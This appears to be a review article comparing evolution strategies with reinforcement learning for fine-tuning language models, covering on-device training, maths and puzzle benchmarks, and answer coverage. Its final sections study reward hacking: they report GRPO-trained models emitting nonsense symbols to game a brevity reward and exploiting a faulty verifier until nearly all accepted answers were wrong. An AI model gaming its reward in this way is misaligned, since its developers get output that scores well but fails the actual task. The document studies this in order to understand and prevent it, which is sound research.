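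Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to repair an existing model. Rounding the 7-billion-weight version of RWKV-7 to 8 bits left it unable to solve any GSM8K problems. They then trained the rounded model to match the original's probabilities for each token of the worked solutions, after which it could again solve some of the problems. *Evolutionary fine tuning of quantized convolution-based deep learning models* (2026) reports a similar recovery in the accuracy of image networks and leaves transformers to future work.

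### Why phone software lacks a backward pass

The low-precision results for ESSA and EGGROLL come from data-centre GPUs, but advocates expect such methods to bring training to much smaller machines. Cognizant's *Quantized Evolution Strategies* (2026), an article from the lab that developed QES, makes the central claim that any system able to run a quantised model can also fine-tune it.

The argument would be strongest if small devices could not backpropagate at all. In August 2026, Geyko and colleagues examined the source code of eleven packages for running or training models, several of them built for phones. Six had no backward pass for quantised weights. Three others, including llama.cpp, first converted the weights back to higher precision, which is slower. ExecuTorch had added a fast backward pass only in July. Apple's MLX contained one, but it had errors and the software never used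 it.

The chip lacks software to read the weights in the order the backward pass needs. In a forward pass, it adds up products of inputs and integer weights. Each group of 64 neighbouring weights shares a scale, so the chip can multiply by that scale once for the whole group. The backward pass reads the same table of weights in the other direction, where each weight in the sum has a different scale. This takes about as much arithmetic but needs a separate program, which developers of software for running models had little reason to write.

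Geyko and colleagues fixed the MLX program and used it to train a 3-billion-weight model on an iPhone 17 Pro. The main weights were stored in 4 bits, and each training run adjusted a LoRA correction to fit one user's past activity. For a history of 405 product reviews, a run took 1.74 hours and used 26.2 kilojoules, or 47% of a battery charge, compared with 2.55 hours and 39.3 kilojoules before the fix.

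They also trained corrections on the phone for 100 users' film-tagging histories. The median run took three minutes, and accuracy across all the test questions rose from 36.6% to 48.6%, nearly the same as when training on a server. Backpropagation is therefore already practical on a recent phone, at least for learning from examples.

Older phones can also fine-tune language models, with more effort. *MobileFineTuner* (2025) reports that several models ran out of memory on two Huawei phones with 8 GB until the researchers added activation checkpointing and three other ways to save memory. All the phones they tested could then finish fine-tuning, but slowly. In one run, the phone had completed only 53 steps after about four hours, when its battery fell below 60%.

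### Can a slow device afford the forward passes?

*Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices* (Song and Tang, 2025) compares training with and without backpropagation on an iPhone 15 Pro Max. Song and Tang, two researchers at Apple, ran MeZO, which does not use backpropagation, and MeBP, their own version of backpropagation. Both methods trained LoRA corrections on one 256-token text per step.

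| Model | MeZO, seconds per step | MeBP, seconds per step | MeZO, peak memory | MeBP, peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 2.7 | 3.9 | 319 MB | 320 MB |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.3 | 18.0 | 554 MB | 662 MB |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 16.9 | 28.6 | 962 MB | 1,029 MB |

MeBP used at most 20% more memory than MeZO. Both programs load the weights for one part of the model at a time, unpack them and discard them after use, so neither needs to hold the whole model in memory. MeBP also keeps its activation checkpoints in the phone's storage. MeZO's large memory advantage on a GPU almost disappears in this set-up.

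A MeZO step was faster than a backpropagation step, but MeZO needed far more steps. In a simulation on a server, Song and Tang gave backpropagation 1,000 steps and MeZO 100,000. Every model still predicted the test text less accurately when trained with MeZO. Song and Tang also tried three improved forward-only methods, including FZOO, on the smallest model. All three trained it faster than MeZO did, but their final results were worse than backpropagation's.

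At the speeds in the table, 1,000 steps of MeBP with the 3-billion-weight model would take 5 hours, and 100,000 steps of MeZO would take 12 days. Song and Tang did not measure energy, but Geyko and colleagues' newer phone drew about 4 watts during training. At that rate, the MeZO run would use about 4.1 megajoules, or 74 full charges of that phone's battery, and the MeBP run would use a little more than one charge.

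These estimates are optimistic, because a phone slows down as it heats up. The iPhone 17 Pro lost about half its initial speed in every long run, mostly within minutes, and pausing between steps only made training slower overall. Training on that phone also required keeping the app open and the screen on, which is inconvenient even for a two-hour run and impractical for a 12-day one.

Methods that use only forward passes can still have an advantage when the model barely fits in memory. On the iPhone 17 Pro, an 8-billion-weight model in 4 bits could train on texts of 256 tokens, but at 512 tokens it exceeded the phone's limit of about 6 GB per app. Backpropagation stores more as length increases, so MeZO could probably have handled longer texts. *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) finds, through theory and numerical tests, that MeZO can reach higher accuracy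 within a device's memory by training a larger model, given enough time.

Training on rewards would take longer still, because the phone has to write the answers, and Qiu and colleagues' Countdown set-up needs 3 million of them. Judging by Geyko and colleagues' timings, a hot phone needs roughly 0.004 seconds per token for a forward pass through their 3-billion-weight model when reading many tokens at once. Even if every answer had only 100 tokens and the phone could write as fast as it reads, the run would take about two weeks. GRPO would also have to generate answers, and neither phone study measured training on rewards, so we don't know how ES and GRPO would compare on a phone.

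If a thousand phones shared those 3 million answers evenly, each would need about 20 minutes. But the resulting model would suit the group rather than the individual user.

### Chips built mainly for running models

Neural processing units (NPUs) are parts of a chip designed to run neural networks using little energy. They often support only the operations that a forward pass needs, at low precision. The software may also compile the model into a fixed program with the weights built in. These limits make backpropagation difficult, but built-in weights are also awkward for ES, which gives each copy of the model different weights. Supplying a small LoRA correction as an extra input would avoid recompiling the model for each copy.

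Microcontrollers, the tiny computers inside sensors and household appliances, have too little memory to run a language model with a billion weights, however it is trained. Song and Tang cite work from 2022 that fine-tuned a small image network on devices with 256 KB of memory, and *ElasticZO* (2025) cites a later method for training on microcontrollers without backpropagation. But a billion-weight language model takes 500 MB even at 4 bits per weight, about 2,000 times the memory of those 256 KB devices.

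Analogue chips store weights as physical quantities such as electrical conductance, and photonic chips compute with light. Both can perform a forward pass as a physical process, but backpropagation needs either extra hardware to send signals backwards or an accurate mathematical model of the chip. ES needs neither, and it would score the chip's real behaviour, including the effects of any manufacturing defects. This is probably the best technical reason to use ES on unusual hardware.

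ES has drawbacks even on analogue chips. Random variation in the chip adds noise to the scores, and some kinds of memory are slow to write and wear out with use. One of Qiu and colleagues' runs tests 15,000 copies of the model, so perturbing and restoring the weights in place would mean writing every weight about 30,000 times. Low-rank noise like EGGROLL's could avoid these writes if a small digital circuit added the noise's effect to each layer's output. ES could therefore work on such chips in principle, but the chips would first have to run a capable language model.

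## Accuracy against reinforcement learning on maths, puzzles and instructions

The memory and communication that ES saves matter only if the trained model answers about as well as one trained with reinforcement learning. ES has beaten reinforcement learning most clearly on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. On maths, two studies that aimed to give ES and GRPO equal computation found that GRPO generally did better when the model had one try at each problem, while ES did better when it had many.

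### Countdown

In a Countdown puzzle, the model has to reach a target number by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing a few given numbers, using each only once. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. A program checks the result, and the model receives a small extra reward for writing its answer in the required format.

Qiu and colleagues trained seven open models on 200 of these puzzles and tested them on 2,000 others. They compared ES with PPO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the spread of the rewards. In the revised paper, some baselines use two small open-source programs, TinyZero and GRPO-Zero, and others use VERL, a library built for large-scale training. The table gives the best baseline from each source.

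| Model | Before training | Best baseline, small programs | Best baseline, VERL | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.8% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
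| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 50.2% | 61.2% |

ES beat every baseline on every model, but the choice of reinforcement learning software mattered about as much as the choice of method. With the small programs, reinforcement learning seemed unable to teach the 0.5-billion-weight model anything. With VERL, the same model reached 13.0% using plain GRPO and 13.5% using Dr. GRPO, close enough to ES that the difference could be chance. Including the VERL runs cuts the average lead of ES over the best baseline across the seven models from 14 points to 7.

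More tuning of reinforcement learning might narrow its gap with ES further. For the small reinforcement learning programs, Qiu and colleagues tried four combinations of learning rate and KL penalty on each model and kept the best. For maths, they ran VERL with its default settings. ES used one set of settings throughout, which is an advantage for anyone who cannot run a search for each new model.

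The computing budget, on the other hand, favoured reinforcement learning. Every method generated the same number of answers, but by Hoy and colleagues' count GRPO needs about five times as much computation per answer as ES. ES therefore probably used much less computation to gain its nine-point lead on the 7-billion-weight model. That lead was measured on single answers, however, and when Gan and Isola chose each trained model's answer by a vote among 50 attempts per puzzle, PPO, GRPO and ES did equally well.

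### Competition maths, Sudoku and ARC-AGI

For harder maths, Qiu and colleagues used ES to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which its developers had already specialised in the subject. An answer earned 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise. They compared the resulting model with three released models that other groups had trained with PPO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO. The five tests included AIME 2024, a contest for strong American high-school students. ES improved on the base model in every test and scored about as well as the reinforcement learning models.

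This comparison is less controlled than the one on Countdown, because the budgets differed and the PPO model was trained on different problems. Qiu and colleagues had no separate validation set, so they chose which ES checkpoints to present by their test scores. They describe this as standard practice in the field, and the competing methods may have benefited from it too. But it favours checkpoints that scored well by chance, particularly on AIME, where each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points.

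Qiu and colleagues also applied ES to two kinds of puzzle that the models could hardly solve beforehand. A 3-billion-weight model improved from about 2% to 69.5% on 4 × 4 Sudoku (the paper's appendix gives 66.5%). The other puzzle, ARC-AGI, requires working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. A 14-billion-weight model, which answered by writing a short program, improved from 0.2% to 29.5%.

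Neither experiment includes a reinforcement learning run, so they show that ES can train models on these tasks but not that it works better than reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues cite a report in which GRPO brought minimal gains on ARC-AGI. The Sudoku run also took a lot of compute, since 32 copies of the model each answered 800 puzzles at each of 2,500 steps, for a total of 64 million answers.

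Some of the Sudoku gain may be easier to achieve than it looks. In the published example, the untrained model returned the sample grid that the prompt included to show the format. Only 288 completed 4 × 4 grids exist, so if the puzzles were drawn from them at random, more than 90% of the test solutions would also have been solutions to training puzzles. A model could do fairly well by learning which grids are possible.

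### ESSA on school maths and instructions

Korotyshova and colleagues compared ESSA with more kinds of reinforcement learning than anyone else, including Online DPO, which has the model write several answers and trains it to prefer the better ones. For GSM8K, they used Qwen2.5-7B and gave every method two hours on eight GPUs. For IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, they used Llama-3.1-8B and gave every method four hours. They averaged accuracies over five runs.

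| Method | GSM8K | Answers generated | IFEval | Answers generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before further training | 72.3% | – | 45.1% | – |
| PPO with LoRA | 79.1% | 15,360 | 55.9% | 51,200 |
| Online DPO with LoRA | 81.8% | 401,408 | 55.9% | 602,112 |
| LoRA-GRPO | 82.3% | 184,320 | 48.3% | 122,880 |
| ESSA | 86.7% | 489,600 | 55.5% | 1,764,000 |
| GRPO on all weights, without SFT | 87.0% | 94,208 | 69.2% | 143,360 |

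On GSM8K, ESSA adjusted only about 3,600 numbers and matched GRPO, which trained all 7 billion weights. Its 4.4-point lead over LoRA-GRPO is less secure. That comparison used corrections of rank 16, but LoRA-GRPO did better at rank 8, reaching 84.7% in the same two hours, which would cut ESSA's lead to two points. When both methods ran at rank 8 and generated about 200,000 answers, ESSA scored 85.3% and LoRA-GRPO 84.7%, too close to separate.

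The PPO baseline also looks weak. In two hours it processed only about 30 batches of 512 answers, while LoRA-GRPO processed 45 batches of 4,096. PPO also has to train a value network, but that alone would hardly make it more than ten times slower per answer, so something else in the set-up probably slowed it down.

On IFEval, ESSA beat LoRA-GRPO by 7.2 points and scored just below PPO and Online DPO. GRPO on all weights scored almost 14 points higher than ESSA, using a twelfth as many answers. Unlike the other runs, it trained every weight and skipped SFT, and the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. Following many kinds of instruction may need changes outside the few directions that ESSA can adjust, or the short SFT stage may have left the model at a poor starting point. Either way, a developer with enough memory for full GRPO would have done much better to use it here.

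Korotyshova and colleagues then tested larger models, the largest in any of the comparisons, on six harder maths tests that ranged from MATH500 to the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. With Qwen2.5-32B, ESSA averaged 44.0% and LoRA-GRPO 42.5%. With the 72-billion-weight model, they averaged 44.7% and 44.5%. ESSA generated three times as many answers as LoRA-GRPO with the smaller model and five times as many with the larger one, where it also used 4-bit weights while LoRA-GRPO used 16-bit weights.

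The published margins of error for the 32-billion-weight model seem too small, though. The reported standard deviation across five runs is 0.1 points on every test. On AIME, with 16 answers to each of 30 problems, a single answer changes the score by 0.2 points, and random sampling should produce a standard deviation several times larger than the reported one. The 1.5-point lead may be real, but the published errors are a poor guide to how reliable it is.

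### EGGROLL and recurrent models

Sarkar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model on Countdown with EGGROLL and with GRPO, using the same single GPU and the same training time for each. EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy and GRPO reached 23%, with three runs of each. EGGROLL also did better than GRPO on GSM8K, with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. In that comparison, EGGROLL tested 8,192 answers at once, while GRPO tested 256. If each update used one full batch, EGGROLL generated about 24 times as many answers in total.

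RWKV-7's architecture helps explain this. Its memory for earlier text stays the same size however long an answer becomes, while a transformer's cache grows with every token. For Qwen2.5-7B the cache takes about 57 KB per token, so 1,024 answers of 5,000 tokens would need almost 300 GB. EGGROLL can use the memory this saves to test more candidates at once, but GRPO needs much of it for the backward pass and the Adam optimizer.

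The advantage disappears on ordinary transformers. Sarkar and colleagues report performance similar to GRPO's when fine-tuning Qwen models. Korotyshova and colleagues ran EGGROLL on Countdown with Qwen2.5-7B, and it did substantially worse than ESSA and the method of Qiu and colleagues. Korotyshova and colleagues had an interest in ESSA doing well, and may have tuned EGGROLL less carefully. Still, most language models in use are transformers, so we can infer little about them from the 35% to 23% result.

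Sarkar and colleagues' largest experiment trained a 14-billion-weight RWKV-7 model for 12 hours on 32 GPUs, with up to 5,000 tokens per answer. Accuracy rose from 13% to 30% on AIME 2024 and from 7% to 33% (about two problems to ten) on AIME 2025. On HMMT 2025, a harder contest, it rose only from 11% to 13%. They did not run GRPO for comparison because Adam's running averages would not fit in memory. This is a practical argument for EGGROLL on this hardware, but it does not show how well GRPO would have done with more GPUs or with LoRA.

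### One answer or many

When a verifier such as a proof checker is available, a user can ask a model the same question a hundred times and keep whichever answer works. In that case, pass@k, the share of problems solved within k tries, matters more than single-answer accuracy. Researchers also call this measure coverage.

Reinforcement learning can reduce coverage because it makes answers that scored well more probable, and rarer correct approaches may almost vanish. In 2025 Yue and colleagues found that a model trained this way could solve fewer problems than its base model when both were given enough tries. Two studies from August 2026 examined whether ES has the same effect.

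In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained six Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on GSM8K. GRPO generated 8 answers to each prompt and ES generated 32. GRPO ran without a KL penalty, so it needed no reference model and took about eight operations per weight for each token. By Hoy and colleagues' count, the two methods therefore used about the same computation. GRPO typically did better with one try at each problem, the two were level at two tries, and ES led by a growing margin with more. With many tries, the Qwen2.5 base models overtook their GRPO-trained versions but never the ES-trained ones.

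They also trained larger models on competition maths and compared them with reinforcement learning models that other groups had released. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they compared against Oat-Zero, a model trained with Dr. GRPO, and counted the problems each method gained and lost relative to the base model.

| Test | Gained by ES | Gained by Oat-Zero | Lost by ES | Lost by Oat-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
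| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 33 | 15 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 16 | 6 | 40 |

Over the three tests, ES gained a net 60 problems, while Oat-Zero lost a net 54. On more than a quarter of the problems it lost, Oat-Zero gave nearly the same wrong answer every time, so more tries would hardly have helped. ES also did better when the model's answers were put to a vote, which needs no checker. With a 32-billion-weight model, ES had a clear lead in coverage only on Minerva.

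Hayes and colleagues work in the same laboratory as Qiu and colleagues, at the technology company Cognizant. The other study, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, is by a separate group, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026). They trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on that and five other tasks. They trained a fourth, a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on harder problems and tested it on four maths benchmarks. They also used 32 perturbations for ES and 8 answers per prompt for GRPO, to equalise computation. The table gives averages over the tasks.

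| Model | One try: base | GRPO | ES | 32 tries: base | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 41.0% | 42.9% | 41.5% | 80.2% | 79.9% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.1% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 78.6% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60.1% | 61.0% | 59.6% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | 47.7% | 52.9% | 49.9% | 77.4% | 78.0% | 78.9% |

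For all four models, GRPO scored higher with one try and ES scored higher with 32, though most of the differences were small. With one try, ES did not always improve on the base model. After ES training on GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 91.0% on GSM8K itself, compared with 91.8% for the base model and 92.3% for GRPO.

Ba and colleagues tried splitting the same total number of updates between ES and GRPO. ES followed by GRPO worked well for the distilled model, which scored 52.3% on one try and 79.2% on 32 tries, the best coverage of all. Llama scored 76.5% on 32 tries with the same order, lower than with either method alone.

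They explain the coverage result by the variety of the population. Suppose one copy solves a problem 90% of the time and another 10%. One answer from each includes a correct one with probability

1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91

Two answers from a single model that succeeds 50% of the time include a correct one with probability

1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

The mixed pair does at least as well whenever the average is the same. But the user of an ES-trained model gets one model, not the population. Ba and colleagues prove that the benefit carries over if the updated model's success rates are close enough to those of a mixture that favours the better copies. The proof assumes this condition, and the difficult part is determining whether a real update meets it.

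Much of Hayes and colleagues' result may have a simpler explanation. In their ES runs the copies always chose the most probable token, while GRPO sampled its answers at random. Under GRPO, a model that gives the right token 60% of the time gets more reward by raising that to 99%. Under ES with greedy decoding, a model already chooses the right token every time at 60%, and a higher probability helps only by keeping that token the most probable when noise disturbs the weights. ES therefore puts less pressure on the model to become certain. Sarkar and colleagues' experiment with four tries fits this account, because ES did reduce the variety of answers there when it trained for success on a single try. If this account is right, the gain in coverage comes partly from greedy decoding in training rather than from searching in the weights.

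ESSA's results on larger models also suggest that evolution strategies don't always solve a wider range of problems than reinforcement learning. With eight tries per problem, ESSA and LoRA-GRPO both averaged 60.2% on the 32-billion-weight model. On the 72-billion-weight model, ESSA averaged 60.5% and LoRA-GRPO 59.9%.

Hayes and colleagues describe several ways to keep reinforcement learning from narrowing a model's range of answers, including KL penalties, periodic resets of the reference model and looser limits on how far an update can raise a probability, but their own GRPO runs used no KL penalty and the standard limits. They argue that such remedies may conflict with the reward and add settings that are hard to tune. That is reasonable, but a fair test of coverage would include at least one of them. It would also try several sampling temperatures, rather than only the 0.6 that Hayes and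 colleagues used, because a model that has become too certain gives more varied answers at a higher temperature.

### How fair the comparisons are

Which method is more accurate depends partly on what the researchers held equal. Korotyshova and colleagues and Sarkar and colleagues gave both methods the same hardware and time, which is the comparison that matters to a developer with a fixed cluster. But this comparison also favours whichever method has the better-optimised software, and in most of these runs ES generated several times as many answers. When both methods generated the same number of answers, ES won on Countdown and tied on GSM8K. GRPO was generally ahead on single answers when computation was roughly equal. Equal computation is the best test of the methods themselves, but no study has applied it to Countdown, where ES has its strongest result.

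It is harder to ensure that both methods are tuned equally well. Korotyshova and colleagues tried nine learning rates for their main GRPO baselines but kept the batch size fixed, and they tried many combinations of rank and population size for ESSA. GRPO has more settings that matter, so the same amount of tuning can be enough for ESSA but too little for GRPO. Advocates of evolution strategies can reply that needing more tuning is itself a drawback of GRPO. That is a reasonable argument for a small team, but a much weaker one for a large laboratory that has already found settings that work on its own models.

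The choice of models and tasks also limits the evidence. Most of the models belong to the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, which date from 2024. Only Korotyshova and colleagues went beyond 32 billion weights, and they adjusted a few thousand numbers instead of all the weights. GSM8K is now too easy to reveal much. Ba and colleagues' 7-billion-weight model solved 98% of its problems within 32 tries before any training. Few experiments have covered long tasks with tools, which now take up much of the effort in post-training. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment on one such task, the simulated shop, ES did slightly worse than GRPO.

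Independent groups have confirmed that ES can train language models with billions of weights. Korotyshova and colleagues used Qiu and colleagues' method to train successfully on Countdown, and Ba and colleagues used a similar method on other tasks. Nobody outside the original group seems to have repeated the full Countdown comparison between ES and well-tuned GRPO on transformers. Ba and colleagues' results make it doubtful that ES's lead on single answers would extend to other tasks.

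None of the papers compared here describes a production model trained with ES. Qiu and colleagues describe the large clusters at frontier laboratories as a future opportunity for the method. Laboratories publish little about how they train their best models, so it is hard to tell from the research literature whether any of them has adopted ES.

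## Human preferences and reward hacking

In the accuracy comparisons, a program could check every answer. RLHF replaces that program with a model of what people prefer, and training can exploit the model's mistakes. When used with such models, ES has matched reinforcement learning in one experiment and earned less reward in another. Its advocates claim it is less prone to reward hacking, but most of the evidence comes from one experiment with two training prompts.

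### Training on a model of people's preferences

In the HelpSteer2 runs, where the reward model ArmoRM scored the answers, Korotyshova and colleagues also measured how training changed Llama-3.1-8B's writing. These figures are for rank-16 LoRA corrections.

| Measure | After SFT | ESSA | LoRA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.815 | 2.913 | 3.220 |
| Mean answer length | 626 | 745 | 722 |
| Generation entropy | 0.642 | 0.735 | 1.973 |
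| Distinct-2 | 0.201 | 0.613 | 0.733 |

LoRA-GRPO earned the higher reward here and at ranks 8 and 32, which contradicts the ESSA abstract's claim that ESSA matches or exceeds LoRA-GRPO on this task.

The other rows help show how each model got its reward. Reward models often favour long answers, so a sharp rise in length can be a sign of hacking. Length rose by 19% with ESSA and 15% with LoRA-GRPO, and Korotyshova and colleagues consider neither increase disproportionate. Distinct-2, the share of two-word sequences that are not repeats, rose a lot with both methods, so the SFT model's answers were probably repetitive.

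The largest difference is in entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. An entropy of 0.642 nats is equivalent to an even choice between about 1.9 tokens, 0.735 to 2.1 and 1.973 to 7.2. ESSA therefore stayed much closer to the SFT model's way of writing. This could make it safer to use with an imperfect reward model, but ESSA also gained only 78% as much reward as LoRA-GRPO, and it can adjust only the strength of directions learned during SFT. A fairer test would compare it with a LoRA-GRPO checkpoint that had earned the same reward. Korotyshova and colleagues report no evaluation of these answers by a separate judge, so LoRA-GRPO's extra reward could come from better answers or from better exploitation of ArmoRM.

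They did use a separate judge in their other preference experiment, which trained Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. ESSA overtook LoRA-GRPO within the first hour and finished with a higher reward on validation prompts, scored by the reward model used in training. GPT-4o then compared the two models' answers to held-out prompts. It preferred each model's answer in 12% of cases and called the other 76% ties.

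ESSA's extra reward therefore came with no improvement that GPT-4o could detect. Some of that reward may have come from learning the reward model's quirks, but the result is not enough to show reward hacking. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which a training reward is hackable if, among the models under consideration, one earns more training reward than another but less of the true reward. ESSA's model would therefore have to be worse, whereas GPT-4o rated the two models level. GPT-4o may also have missed real differences. The margin of error on the difference between the two 12% figures would be about 10 percentage points with 100 prompts and about 3 with 1,000. Since GPT-4o compared the trained models only with each other, the result also doesn't show whether either was better than the SFT model.

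### Two prompts and a reward for brevity

The claim about reward hacking comes from Qiu and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. For each prompt they wrote the shortest correct answer, s, and scored the model's answer, y, by

R = −|length of y − length of s|

with length counted in characters. There were only two training prompts. One asked for 3 + 5, with "8" as the target, and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, with "No" as the target. Eight test prompts asked for such things as the capital of France. Because the reward ignores everything except length, any single character earns full marks on the sum. It is a deliberately poor reward, which makes it useful for studying hacking.

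Qiu and colleagues ran GRPO without a KL penalty and with ten penalty strengths from β = 0.01 to β = 1. They ran ES without a KL penalty at three noise scales. Both methods produced 30 answers per prompt at each of 1,000 steps, and every setting was repeated four times. They then sampled 20 answers to each test prompt and measured the reward and the KL divergence from the original model, which they treat as a sign of how much of its earlier behaviour has changed. They rescaled the reward so that 1 means exactly the target length and 0 means 2,000 characters away from it. The table shows the settings with an average reward above 0.85, with standard deviations across runs.

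| Method | Reward | Average distance from target, characters | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 (some runs hacked) | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 266 | 0.861 ± 0.614 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 (some runs hacked) | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 258 | 1.354 ± 0.873 |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 178 | 1.591 ± 0.811 |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 238 | 1.384 ± 1.187 |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 222 | 0.274 ± 0.096 |
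| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 162 | 0.813 ± 0.212 |

Qiu and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence and, for each method, drew a curve through the models that no other model beat on both measures. ES had higher reward than GRPO at the same divergence along these curves. In their table, ES with σ = 0.0015 had slightly higher reward than the best GRPO setting, with about half the divergence.

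With β at 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes hacked the reward by producing short answers made of nonsensical symbols instead of words. A larger β prevented this. Lowering GRPO's learning rate kept the model closer to the original, but at the two lowest rates its answers hardly became shorter. GRPO therefore needed careful tuning on this task. ES did not, and it produced no hacked answers even though nothing in its reward discouraged them.

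The figures are less precise than they look because Qiu and colleagues excluded hacked runs, leaving fewer than four runs in each of the first two rows. This may be why divergence was lower without a KL penalty than with one, even though the penalty is meant to reduce it. They also report that GRPO's rewards varied 15.5 times as much between runs as ES's, but that ratio compares the most variable GRPO setting in the table with the less variable ES setting. Comparing the least variable GRPO setting with the more variable ES setting gives a ratio of about five.

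More importantly, neither reward nor KL divergence measures whether a short answer is right. The answers from ES were also 162 characters or more from the target on average, so ES could still have gained much more reward. Longer training might have led it to hack the reward too.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, independently tested the divergence result but not the hacking result. They trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in turn, with no KL penalty for either method. After training on the first task, Countdown, the KL divergence on that task was 0.21 with ES and 0.38 with GRPO, consistent with Qiu and colleagues' finding. But later training on maths changed the model's behaviour on chemistry questions by 0.62 with ES and only 0.01 with GRPO. They conclude that the advantage of ES is not universal. Low divergence on the trained task is weak evidence that ES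 leaves the rest of a model's behaviour unchanged.

### Why noise might protect against narrow exploits

Qiu and colleagues' main explanation is that ES maximises the average reward over a neighbourhood of weights, while reinforcement learning maximises the reward of a single model. If a small change to a model's weights would break an exploit, most noisy copies of the model score badly, so ES is unlikely to move towards those weights.

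Suppose ordinary good behaviour earns a reward of 0.8 over a wide region. An exploit earns 1, but only while one particular combination of weights stays within a certain distance of its best value, and earns 0 beyond that. If the distance is 0.1σ, only 8% of the copies centred on the exploit land inside it, so their average reward is 0.08 and ES does better with ordinary behaviour. At 1.28σ, 80% land inside and the two averages are equal. At any greater distance, the exploit has the higher average. If the exploit depends on ten independent combinations of weights, the distance for each has to exceed about 2.29σ for the exploit to have the higher average. ES therefore protects better against exploits that depend on many precise settings.

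The idea goes back to *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which compared ES with an ordinary gradient follower on simple two-variable landscapes. On one, reward rose along a steadily narrowing path. The gradient follower reached the end, but ES with noise of σ = 0.12 stopped early because too many copies would have fallen off the path. With less noise, ES went further.

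They also trained networks of about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk, using ES, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, a forerunner of PPO. Among networks that walked about equally well, those trained by ES were the most robust to random changes to their weights. Qiu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that ES is inherently less susceptible to reward hacking, but a network that had found a robust way to hack its reward would do equally well on this test.

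Lehman and colleagues' other landscapes show that noise can also work against the developer. In one, a ring of high reward surrounded a hole with none. With σ = 0.16, ES settled in the middle of the hole because most copies landed on the ring. This would leave the developer with the model at the centre, which scored worst. In another landscape, ES with σ = 0.18 crossed a gap with no reward and reached higher ground that the plain gradient follower could not reach. It could reach an exploit in the same way. Noise also makes it harder to learn a desirable behaviour that needs precise weights.

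Dailey and colleagues found that a real language model can keep improving under ES while all its noisy copies score worse than it does. The final model's high score can therefore depend partly on precise settings that its neighbours lack, which the neighbourhood argument suggests ES should avoid.

Qiu and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation for the brevity result. GRPO picks each token at random, so it can produce a nonsense symbol by chance and then reinforce it. At 30 answers per prompt, 1,000 steps on both prompts produce 60,000 answers. If a high-reward symbol had a fixed one-in-a-thousand chance of opening an answer, GRPO would try it about 60 times. Under ES with greedy decoding, a copy produces that symbol only if the noise makes it the most probable token. On this account, ES avoided the exploit because it never found it, whether or not the exploit was narrow.

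Two experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could add noise with σ = 0.001 to a model that GRPO had taught to write nonsense. If most of the noisy copies still wrote short nonsense, the exploit would be broad, and the neighbourhood argument could not explain why ES avoided it. They could also run ES with randomly sampled tokens. If it then began to hack the reward, greedy decoding had probably been preventing it.

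### Flaws that every copy can exploit

Many reward errors extend across a wide region of weight space. If a reward model gives longer answers higher scores, a model can exploit it by writing more, and will still do so after small changes to its weights. The average reward over the neighbourhood is then inflated about as much as the reward at its centre, so ES will move towards wordier models.

The definition in *Multi-Reward Hacking* leads to the same conclusion, since it compares two rewards over a set of models regardless of how the models are trained. A different optimiser can produce a different model, but it can't correct the reward.

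*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a short GRPO run in which the verifier accepted some wrong answers and the starting model already exploited this flaw. Over 20 rounds, with 16 answers per round, the share of answers accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Wrong answers made up 56% of accepted answers at the start and almost 98% by the end. The same pattern appeared in all five repetitions and from a second starting model.

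The experiment did not include ES, but the ES update would not protect against such a flaw. Suppose one copy of the model answers 6 of 16 questions correctly and fools the verifier on none. Another answers 3 correctly and fools it on 7. Their scores are 6 and 10, so ES moves the model towards the second copy. Exploration doesn't help either, because the exploit is already common. As with GRPO, the developer has to repair the verifier or stop training early.

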